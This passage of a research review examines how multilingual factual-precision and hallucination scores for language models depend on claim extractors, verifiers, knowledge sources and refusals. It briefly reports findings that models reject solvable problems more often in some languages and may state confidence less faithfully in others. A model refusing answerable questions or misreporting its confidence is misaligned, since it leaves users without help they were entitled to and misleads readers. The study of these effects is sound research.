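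| Mistral 7B | 81% → 82% | 77% → 85% | 57% → 75% |

Translation greatly helped the two weaker verifiers in Bengali but slightly hurt GPT-4. With Mistral as the verifier, Spanish text scored 26 points higher than Bengali text before translation and 13 points higher after it. The native speakers found almost no gap, so a study that used Mistral on the original text would have reported a large difference in truthfulness that came mostly from the verifier and its sources.

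Translation helped partly by improving the search for relevant passages. When Gemini checked its own Bengali text against a single Wikipedia page, translating before the search raised its accuracy from 72% to 80%, while translating after the search lowered it to 70%. On GPT-4's Bengali text, translating before the search made no difference, and translating afterwards lowered accuracy by almost six points.

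A small trial in *Multi-FAct* also suggests that verification is the obstacle. GPT-3.5 split French and Korean answers into claims without translation, and native Korean speakers found the Korean claims reasonably good. The scores were unreliable because one component of the verifier existed only for English. Without that component, scores for the round-trip biographies were 17 points too high on average. All these verifiers are old, and the results for GPT-4 suggest that a strong current model would gain little from translation in languages with as much text as Bengali.

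### Five extraction methods in four languages

*Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (August 2026) gives the most detailed test of writing English claims directly from text in other languages. Its benchmark, CLAW-4L, pairs English Wikipedia biographies of 300 women with versions in French, Chinese or Azerbaijani, a close relative of Turkish. The researchers selected 300 English sentences and 100 in each of the other languages. Three annotators listed the claims in each sentence in English.

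GPT-5.1 then extracted claims with adapted versions of five English methods. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged whether each extracted claim had exactly the same content as an annotated one. The table gives F1 scores for exact matches as percentages.

| Method | English | French | Chinese | Azerbaijani | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnDScore | 11.6 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| FActScore | 27.8 | 35.2 | 26.3 | 39.5 | 32.2 |
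| FactCheck-GPT | 43.7 | 49.9 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| VeriScore | 46.9 | 52.9 | 42.9 | 55.1 | 49.5 |
| Claimify | 72.4 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| Average | 40.5 | 45.5 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 43.3 |

The method mattered far more than the language. The best and worst methods differed by 54 points on average, while the languages differed by 5. English had the lowest average of the four languages. Azerbaijani was the easiest language for three methods and the hardest for Claimify. The sentences differed between languages, so small gaps between languages may reflect the sentences used.

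Claimify's lead is probably exaggerated, because the annotators revised drafts that GPT-5.1 had written with a pipeline adapted from Claimify. People who correct a draft tend to keep its level of detail, so another method could lose points for splitting the same content differently. But DnDScore does have a weakness. It splits a sentence before adding context, which can copy the same context into several overlapping claims.

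Azerbaijani annotators also agreed with one another less often. Their exact-match F1 was 73.9%, against 80.3% in English, 81.9% in Chinese and 85.7% in French. Claimify's score was about 90% of the annotators' in both Azerbaijani and English, though the two measures differ in some details and are only roughly comparable. Claimify's lower score in Azerbaijani may therefore reflect less consistent annotation as well as worse extraction.

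### Fewer claims in Azerbaijani

These results also roughly show whether GPT-5.1 over-counts or under-counts claims, because dividing recall by precision, as with BenchIE, approximates the number of extracted claims per annotated claim.

| Method | English | French | Chinese | Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnDScore | 1.78 | 1.88 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| FActScore | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.29 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
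| VeriScore | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Claimify | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.99 |

All five methods have a lower ratio in Azerbaijani than in English, by 20% for FActScore's method, 8% for VeriScore and 5% or less for the others. The ratios in French and Chinese are not consistently higher or lower than in English. This pattern would be expected if extractors split the long words of an agglutinative language less finely. The drop is largest for FActScore's method, which is one of the two that split most finely.

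It is still weak evidence. The published figures are averages over sentences, and sentences without any exact match contribute nothing to the ratio. The scoring also gives repeated claims reduced credit, which distorts the ratio. All five methods used the same model on the same 100 Azerbaijani sentences, so their results are not independent. Azerbaijani also has much less training text than the other three languages, which could have the same effect.

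The annotated lists can't answer this question because the researchers chose equal numbers of sentences with one, two, three, and four or more draft claims in each language. The averages, between 2.6 and 2.8 claims per sentence, are therefore similar by design.

### When the extractor fills a gap

The adapted Claimify still removes unverifiable content, resolves ambiguities, and then splits the sentence into claims, but its first step now also rewrites the sentence in English. The method therefore includes sentence-by-sentence translation, and an evaluator could save and inspect the translations.

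This order creates a problem for dropped subjects. Suppose a Chinese biography of Collins mentions John Young and continues with a sentence that means "later moved to Houston", with no subject. The first step has to supply "he", "they" or a name to write the sentence in English. Its prompt leaves ambiguous pronouns for the second step to handle. But if the first step has written "he" where the original could also mean both men, the second step may treat it as an ordinary pronoun and replace it with "Collins". Checking for ambiguity before writing any English would avoid this.

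Hedges are at similar risk. The last prompt has a separate field for hedges such as "reportedly" and "according to some accounts", which an evaluator could use to score reported claims separately. But the first step removes speculative content, so a hedge may disappear before the model fills in that field. The field must also contain the exact hedging word or phrase, which doesn't exist if the original marks hearsay with a verb ending. The researchers note that hedges are rare in biographies, so these sentences would reveal few such losses.

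### Both routes on the same biographies

CLAW-4L also allows a direct comparison of the two routes. For the three longest biographies in each language other than English, the researchers used GPT-5.1 to extract English claims from the original. They then translated the biographies with five systems and ran the same extractor on the translations. The table shows how well the claims from the best translation matched those from the original. "Loose" also counts partial matches.

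| Language | Loose match (F1) | Exact match (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 93.8% | 49.0% |
| Azerbaijani | 92.1% | 35.1% |
| Chinese | 86.5% | 35.8% |

Translating before extraction and extracting claims directly in English recover mostly the same content but express it differently. For the translations with the best exact-match scores, precision and recall are similar, which suggests that the two methods also produce similar numbers of claims. Translation errors explain some of the mismatches, but an extractor may also produce different lists when run twice on the same text. Repeating the direct extraction would show how much of the mismatch comes from this variation between runs.

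The choice of translation system also matters. M2M100, an older system built only for translation, reached a loose match of 63.9% in Chinese. A study that translates with a weak system may therefore lose a substantial part of an answer before it extracts any claims.

### Claims per sentence in the richer biographies

The full biographies in CLAW-4L average 89 claims in the other languages and 31 in English, mostly because the non-English texts are longer. The table gives claims per sentence and per token. The researchers used parallel translations to adjust the token counts for differences in how many tokens each language needs to express the same content.

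| Biographies | Claims per sentence, English version | Claims per sentence, other version | Claims per 100 tokens, English version | Claims per 100 tokens, other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Chinese | 1.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Azerbaijani | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

Chinese has over 40% more claims per sentence than English but only 6% more per 100 corrected tokens. The difference per sentence therefore comes mainly from longer sentences, which is consistent with how Chinese often joins clauses with commas. In claims per 100 corrected tokens, Chinese and Azerbaijani are both closer to English than French is, although French grammar is the most similar to English of the three.

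Even so, these figures can't show how language affects claim counts. The versions are independent articles rather than translations, so differences in content can't be separated from differences in splitting. The researchers also favoured women whose non-English biography was longer after the token correction, because they wanted biographies that could add information to the English versions. A long article may include lists of films or match results, which yield many claims per sentence, while a short one may stay general. But an article may also be long because it is wordy, which would have the opposite effect.

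### Facts defined outside any language

Another option is to define the facts before looking at any sentence. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) starts from Wikidata, a database in which each statement has a subject, a property and a value, such as (Michael Collins; date of birth; 31 October 1930). Qualifiers can add conditions such as a start date. FactNet links 1.7 billion of these statements to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. It groups statements with the same content into one unit, so Collins's date of birth counts once, whether a Turkish verb or an English clause expresses it.

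An evaluator could turn such units into a checklist. Suppose the checklist has 30 facts about Collins, and an answer gives 18 of them correctly and 2 incorrectly. Accuracy is then 18/20, or 0.90, and coverage is 18/30, or 0.60. Neither figure depends on how many claims an extractor would find, and the same 30 facts apply in every language.

FactNet doesn't do this by itself. It searches text for values that Wikidata already contains, so a wrong birth date would produce no match. A scorer would have to look for each property in the answer and compare its value with Wikidata's. It would still miss most hedges and any invented events outside the checklist, so a checklist could supplement claim extraction but not replace it.

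The quality of the matching also varies by language, even though the units are the same in every language. Human checkers found that 92% of FactNet's links were correct overall, with 94% correct in the best-resourced group of languages and 88% in the least-resourced group. The matching missed 17% of facts in the best-resourced group and 36% in the least-resourced group. For dates and other facts about time, it missed 22% and 51%, respectively.

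Two answers in different languages that each contained 20 facts from the checklist would get counts of about 17 and 13 at these overall rates. The gap could be larger for a model's answers, because 55% of FactNet's links rely on hyperlinks or infoboxes, which plain text lacks. A language model could do the matching instead, but it would again have to read the Turkish verb correctly.

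## What published comparisons between languages can and cannot show

A factual precision score depends on what the model wrote, how the extractor split it into claims, what the knowledge source covers and how well the verifier judges each claim. If a model scores lower in Bengali than in Spanish, any of these could be the reason. Most published comparisons report only the final score, but a few contain enough detail to estimate how much each factor contributes.

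### Comparisons that count claims

*Multi-FAct* compared model-written biographies of national leaders in office in 2015. After the non-English biographies were translated into English, Mistral 7B split all the biographies into claims and checked them against English Wikipedia. The table gives factual precision for four of the models, in per cent.

| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
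|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57 | 62 | 58 | 70 |
| Spanish | 57 | 63 | 59 | 70 |
| German | 57 | 63 | 60 | 66 |
| French | 59 | 61 | 58 | 64 |
| Swahili | 59 | 62 | 65 | 62 |
| Bengali | 12 | 58 | 58 | 36 |
| Arabic | 24 | 53 | 51 | 45 |
| Korean | 18 | 48 | 52 | 45 |
| Chinese | 40 | 49 | 53 | 43 |

Models make more claims in English, but English has no clear lead in precision. GPT-4's Bengali biographies were nearly as precise as its English ones but contained fewer claims. GPT-4 Turbo's precision differed by at most two points across five languages, and GPT-4o was most precise in Swahili.

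The gap between English and Bengali fell from 45 points with GPT-3.5 to zero with GPT-4o. The translator, extractor, verifier and knowledge source stayed the same, so most of the improvement must come from what the models wrote. This is good evidence that some published gaps are real differences in truthfulness. It is also a reason not to apply these four gaps, which all date from 2023 or 2024, to current models.

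*Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families in 19 languages. The models wrote biographies of 485 people who had Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages, and Mistral 7B again extracted and checked the claims. The scores used the length penalty whose printed formula is harsher than FActScore's.

The study had three set-ups. In one, the researchers asked the models in English to answer in another language. In the other two, they asked in the language of the answer, then either translated the answers and checked them against English Wikipedia or checked them against Wikipedia in the original language. The table gives mean scores, with the average number of claims in brackets.

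| Amount of text on the web | English request, English Wikipedia | Native request, English Wikipedia | Native request, native Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (English only) | 73.7% (79) | 71.8% (82) | 70.3% (103) |
| High (5 languages, such as Spanish) | 70.2% (68) | 69.3% (73) | 58.5% (65) |
| Medium (8, such as Turkish) | 64.7% (54) | 61.3% (59) | 47.8% (49) |
| Low (5, such as Swahili) | 56.9% (38) | 47.6% (34) | 44.4% (53) |

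For English, the average number of claims is 82 in one of the last two columns and 103 in the other, although the columns should be identical because the request and the Wikipedia pages are the same. One possible reason is that GPT-4, which did the translating, condensed text that was already in English. The score differs by only 1.5 points, as expected if the additional claims are true about as often as the rest.

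In the other rows, the last two columns are also scores for the same answers. The native route yielded 11% fewer claims than the translate-first route in the high group and 17% fewer in the medium group, but 56% more in the low group. A ranking of languages by claim count would therefore depend heavily on the route.

Even on the native route, the extractor wrote its claims in English for most languages without being told to, so the verifier often had to compare an English claim with a passage in another language. The method also makes mistakes when the source contains every claim. When Chataigner and colleagues checked English Wikipedia pages against themselves, the scores were typically between 90% and 100%.

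### Comparisons that count tokens or answers

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, estimated the share of wrong tokens rather than wrong claims. They generated 51,133 questions in 30 languages from Wikipedia articles, collected answers from 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and trained a detector to mark wrong stretches of text. The detector was given the source article, but the models answered without any reference text.

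Because the detector makes mistakes, the researchers corrected its count. If it marks $H$ of $N$ tokens, a share $P$ of the marked tokens is really wrong, and it finds a share $R$ of all the wrong tokens, then the estimated error rate is

$$\frac{P \times H}{R \times N}$$

The models' average rates of wrong tokens ranged from 7% to 12%. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate of any language at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%. The rate did not correlate with a language's share of web text or the size of its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more wrong tokens in total, but not a higher proportion.

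The correction is uncertain. For 25 of the languages, $P$ and $R$ come only from answers in which GPT-4 had inserted errors on purpose. The other five also have human labels. For Llama 3 8B, GPT-4's labels give an error rate of 11.8% in both Russian and Turkish, while human labels give 10.0% in Russian and 13.2% in Turkish. Random errors of this size in the rates for 30 languages could hide a moderate link between those rates and the amount of training text.

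*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) did find such a link in four languages. Five models read a Wikipedia passage and answered a question about it, and a detector marked any part of the answer that the passage didn't support. The table shows the smallest and largest models.

| Language | Qwen3-0.6B, tokens | Qwen3-0.6B, answers with an error | Cogito 70B, tokens | Cogito 70B, answers with an error |
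|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| German | 9% | 17% | 5% | 6% |
| Danish | 17% | 52% | 7% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 60% | 15% | 19% |

Thoresen and Smart report errors by token and by answer, and Icelandic has the highest rate on both measures for all five models, so the unit of measurement doesn't explain why this result differs from the 30-language study. The unit does affect the size of the gaps between languages. With the smallest model, Icelandic has twice the Danish error rate in tokens but only 15% more answers with an error.

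Model size is an unlikely explanation, because the pattern appears at both 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, and the models in the larger study fall between these sizes. The choice of languages could matter more. All four are Germanic, so differences in grammar and script interfere less than they would among 30 varied languages. But with only four languages, this order would appear by chance one time in 24 even if the amount of training text had no effect.

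The tasks and the detectors also differ. A model answering from memory can keep to what it knows and say little, whereas a model given an Icelandic passage has to find a specific detail, so poor reading leads directly to errors. Thoresen and Smart didn't correct for the detector's mistakes, and they warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages with less training text. The task and the missing correction seem the most likely reasons for the disagreement. Running both detectors on the same Icelandic answers would show how much of the disagreement comes from the detectors.

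### The knowledge source and the verifier

Vu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on what causes a gap between languages. Native speakers checked claims from 32 biographies in each of three languages, first against Wikipedia in that language and then against the whole internet.

| Text by | Source | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Wikipedia | 75.3% | 60.9% | 57.8% |
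| | Internet | 82.9% | 69.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4 | Wikipedia | 88.4% | 81.9% | 61.2% |
| | Internet | 97.3% | 90.5% | 97.5% |

Gemini's Spanish text scores 17.5 points higher than its Bengali text when claims are checked against Wikipedia, but only 0.9 points higher when they are checked against the internet. With the same change, GPT-4's Spanish text goes from 27.2 points ahead of its Bengali text to 0.2 points behind. The Bengali claims were mostly true, but Bengali Wikipedia didn't contain the evidence for them.

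The gap between Spanish and Arabic hardly changes, from 14.4 to 13.7 points for Gemini and from 6.5 to 6.8 for GPT-4. Poor Wikipedia coverage therefore explains the Bengali gap but not the Arabic one.

Vu and colleagues also had Gemini score the same claims automatically, checking each one against eight Wikipedia passages. Comparing the three sets of scores splits each automatic gap into three parts. The difference between the automatic gap and the human gap on Wikipedia comes from the verifier and its passage search. The change in the human gap when people check claims against the internet instead of Wikipedia comes from the knowledge source. The rest comes from what the model wrote, how GPT-4 split it into claims, and which people the biographies described. The figures are in points, and a positive number favours Spanish.

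| Text by | Spanish compared with | Automatic gap | Verifier and search | Knowledge source | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Bengali | 19.5 | +2.0 | +16.6 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4 | Bengali | 19.8 | −7.4 | +27.4 | −0.2 |
| Gemini Pro | Arabic | 6.9 | −7.5 | +0.7 | +13.7 |
| GPT-4 | Arabic | −0.9 | −7.4 | −0.3 | +6.8 |

Automatic scoring makes GPT-4 look about as truthful in Arabic as in Spanish and far less truthful in Bengali. The human check against the internet gives the opposite result. But the samples are small. If scores for single biographies vary by about 15 points, a mid-range figure in *Multi-FAct*, the difference between two languages has a standard error of almost 4 points. Gemini's 13.7-point gap in Arabic is probably real, but GPT-4's 6.8-point gap could be due to chance.

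Checking answers in every language against English Wikipedia keeps the source the same, but its coverage varies by subject. Vu and colleagues found that English Wikipedia covered Bengali figures better than Bengali Wikipedia did, but less well than it covered international figures. Using one English source for all languages therefore still disadvantages answers about local people.

A newer comparison shows how much scores can depend on the search for evidence. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two small models about rivers, natural disasters and cars in English and Chinese. GPT-5's answers about disasters scored 66% in English and 40% in Chinese when the verifier saw only the Wikipedia page on the disaster. When the researchers added pages from a Wikipedia search, the English score fell to 63% and the Chinese score to 18%.

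The answers hadn't changed, and extra evidence doesn't affect whether a claim is true. The verifier receives only the five top-ranked passages, so irrelevant pages may have pushed out useful ones. Llama extracted and checked the English claims, while Qwen did this for the Chinese ones. The questions also differed because the Chinese test covered only subjects with a Chinese Wikipedia page.

Braslavski and colleagues ran one check in which splitting text into claims could not affect the result. They took claims that people had already judged in the original FActScore study and translated them and their supporting pages into Chinese. The automatic score was 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from the human judges. The 7.8-point gap must come from translation or the verifier, but without an automatic score for the English originals, it isn't clear how much of the gap is specific to Chinese.

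Other studies confirm that verifiers are often weaker outside English. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), models detected false content best in English and worst in Hindi, with Arabic and Turkish in between. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave Llama 3.1 8B false claims together with articles that refuted them. The model rejected 80% of the English claims but only 25% of the Greek ones. With machine translation into English, it rejected 64% of the Greek claims.

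### How much splitting could matter

These comparisons don't measure splitting directly, but the formulas for factual precision limit how much it could contribute to score differences between languages. Suppose 80% of a model's statements are true in both English and Korean. The extractor splits true and false statements equally finely in English, but in Korean it finds 20% more claims in each false statement than in each true one. The odds of a claim being true would then fall from 4 in English to 4/1.2, or 3.33, in Korean, and the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.77.

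A 20% difference in the number of claims affects other scores much more. In the last three rows below, the extractor finds 20% fewer claims overall, but the same share of them are true.

| Effect of the extractor | Score | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more claims per false statement | Precision | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 20% fewer claims overall | Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50 claims become 40 | F1@K, with K = 64 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
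| 10 claims become 8 | Precision with FActScore's length penalty | 0.80 | 0.62 |

A 20% difference between languages in how many claims a text is split into is an assumption. In the closest measurement, GPT-5.1 using FActScore's method found 20% fewer claims in Azerbaijani than in English, relative to the human lists. That figure covers all claims, and nobody appears to have measured true and false statements separately in two languages.

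It is more informative to calculate how uneven the splitting would have to be to explain a published gap. This table shows the odds for the higher score divided by the odds for the lower one.

| Comparison | Scores | Extra claims needed per false statement |
|---|---|---|
| *Multi-FAct*, GPT-4, English and Chinese | 61.5% and 48.7% | 68% |
| Chataigner and colleagues, native route, English and the medium group | 70.3% and 47.8% | 159% |
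| Braslavski and colleagues, GPT-5 on disasters, English and Chinese | 66% and 40% | 191% |
| Vu and colleagues, Gemini Pro, internet, Spanish and Arabic | 82.9% and 69.2% | 116% |

To produce the gap in the last row, for example, the extractor's ratio of claims per false statement to claims per true statement would have to be more than twice as high in Arabic as in Spanish. Nothing in the research on extraction suggests differences this large, so splitting alone is very unlikely to explain these gaps.

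Small gaps between languages can come from differences in how finely statements are split into claims. In *Multi-FAct*, GPT-4 scores between 61.3% and 63.3% in Spanish, German, Swahili, English and French. At these levels, splitting false statements into 10% more claims lowers a score by over two points, enough to move a language from the top of this group to the bottom.

The calculation accounts only for how finely true and false statements are split. If the extractor supplies the wrong subject for a dropped pronoun, it turns true claims into false ones, and the score can fall much further than calculated.

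### Equal precision and unequal honesty

A model can have the same factual precision in two languages even if it is more honest in one of them, because precision doesn't measure confidence, refusals or how much the model says.

The refusals in Vu and colleagues' study are a striking example. The table gives the numbers for each model's 100 answers per language.

| Model | Language | Relevant | Refused | Irrelevant |
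|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Spanish | 72 | 27 | 1 |
| | Arabic | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| | Bengali | 68 | 3 | 29 |
| Gemini Pro | Spanish | 62 | 11 | 27 |
| | Arabic | 61 | 2 | 37 |
| | Bengali | 60 | 0 | 40 |

GPT-4 refused 27 requests in Spanish and three in Bengali, and gave one irrelevant answer in Spanish and 29 in Bengali. The scores exclude both kinds of answer, so they don't reflect this difference. When people checked its claims against the internet, GPT-4 scored 97.3% in Spanish and 97.5% in Bengali, although it admitted ignorance far more often in Spanish.

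A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is more honest, because it may also refuse questions it could answer. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested this with solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek, after warning the models that some problems might have no solution. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 recognised unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they rejected solvable ones more often in French and Greek than in English. A model adapted to Greek rejected more problems of both kinds in Greek. A fair comparison needs to count justified and unjustified refusals separately.

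A model can also score well by making few claims. If its Bengali biography of a politician gives only a name, office and country, it may match the precision of a full English biography without testing the model on anything difficult. Such brevity isn't dishonest, but the equal scores then come from easier claims in Bengali than in English.

Differences in confidence are harder to interpret. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. It measured how often each model gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The average was 82% in English and 60% in the African languages; chance would be 50% in both cases.

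The questions were translations of one another, but the models answered them less accurately in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions to equalize accuracy, the gap almost disappeared, because the models' confidence was also a poor guide to correctness on hard English questions. When the comparison instead used questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but so did most of the difference in accuracy. The study therefore can't show whether the gap comes from poorer self-assessment in these languages or just from lower accuracy.

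In the African languages on this test, but not in English, the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy less well than their token probabilities did. This result bears more directly on honesty, because it could mean that the models report their confidence less faithfully in those languages. But the two measures came from separate prompts, which the models sometimes answered differently.

Precision also doesn't measure how certain the wording sounds. Grimbly cites a study by Rathi and colleagues (2025) of five widely used languages, in which expressions of high certainty often accompanied wrong answers and people relied heavily on those expressions. If a model writes "definitely" before its errors in one language and "probably" in another, readers of the first language are worse off even though the precision is the same. Grammatical hearsay markers make certainty even harder to compare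 across languages.

### A sounder comparison

A better study would first test the extractor on text with known content. Native speakers of each language could write short passages from the same table of facts, such as dates, places and job titles. Writing from a table avoids the English sentence structure that translated passages inherit. The researchers would change some entries so that they knew which statements were false, and label others as rumours to give the writers a reason to use hedges and evidentials.

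Several people per language would then list the claims in each passage, under rules that don't depend on word order. Comparing these lists with the extractor's gives its recall, which researchers should report separately for true and false claims. If the extractor finds a share $r_T$ of the true claims and $r_F$ of the false ones, and doesn't invent or repeat any, the measured precision $P'$ can be corrected to $P$:

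$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{P'}{1-P'} \times \frac{r_F}{r_T}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.70 in Korean, and the extractor finds 90% of the true Korean claims but only 75% of the false ones. Correcting for the missed claims lowers the score to 0.66.

The second stage would score the models' own answers. The questions should suit each language, since a translated set favours subjects that are well known in English. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of 2,746 long-form questions built directly in Chinese, and Chinese models did particularly well on it. The size and even the direction of a gap can therefore depend on which models and subjects a study includes. Using both shared and local questions would show both effects.

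Native speakers should check a sample of claims against the whole internet, as Vu and colleagues' annotators did, to measure the automatic verifier's errors and the gaps in its source. Detecting a 3-point difference between two languages with 80% power takes about 400 answers per language, if scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 32 answers per language, only a difference of more than 10 points could be detected with the same power. Asking about the same people in both languages would reduce the number of answers needed.

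Researchers should report precision, the claim count and the refusal rate separately, and they should also measure certainty on its own. Native speakers could rate how sure each statement sounds for its genre, and researchers could compare these ratings with the model's probabilities on questions of similar difficulty.

### Fixed statements

Another check needs no extraction because models judge statements that researchers have prepared in advance. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all 2,500 statements in each of eight languages, and five models labelled them true or false. Every language therefore has the same number of statements with the same content.

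The table shows three of the models in three of the languages. The last column is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, so a model that guesses at random scores about 0 whichever answer it gives more often.

| Model | Language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 80% | 72% | 52 |
| | German | 85% | 53% | 38 |
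| | Korean | 88% | 27% | 16 |
| Qwen3-14B | English | 58% | 68% | 26 |
| | German | 43% | 71% | 14 |
| | Korean | 22% | 77% | −1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 75% | 84% | 59 |
| | German | 72% | 84% | 56 |
| | Korean | 67% | 84% | 52 |

Llama accepts a larger share of true statements in Korean than in English, but it also accepts nearly three-quarters of the false Korean statements, so it mostly answers "true". Qwen has the opposite bias and rejects most Korean statements, true or false. Neither model distinguishes true from false in Korean nearly as well as in English. Gemini's results are similar in all three languages, although it may have an advantage because it wrote the statements.

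Such biases would distort claim-by-claim scores if the same model checked claims without evidence. For a text with a true precision of 0.80, Llama's acceptance rates would give a score of 0.85 in Korean and 0.70 in English. The Korean text would look more truthful, even though the Korean judgements are less reliable. Retrieved evidence should reduce the bias but may not eliminate it.

Tests that use fixed statements also have limits. Park and colleagues could check the wording only in the four languages they knew, so an awkward sentence in another language could look like a gap in the model's knowledge. They treated a changed fact as false if Wikidata didn't contain it, but Wikidata is incomplete, so a few of those statements may be true. They also used only facts whose subject, property and object all have names in all eight languages, which favours internationally known subjects.

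Judging a prepared statement is also a different task from writing an answer. A model may reject a false date in a statement but still invent one in a biography, and the test doesn't measure refusals, hedging or how much a model writes. The statements are short encyclopedic facts with explicit subjects, so they are comparable across languages but lack the dropped subjects, hearsay markers and long clause chains that make claims hard to extract.
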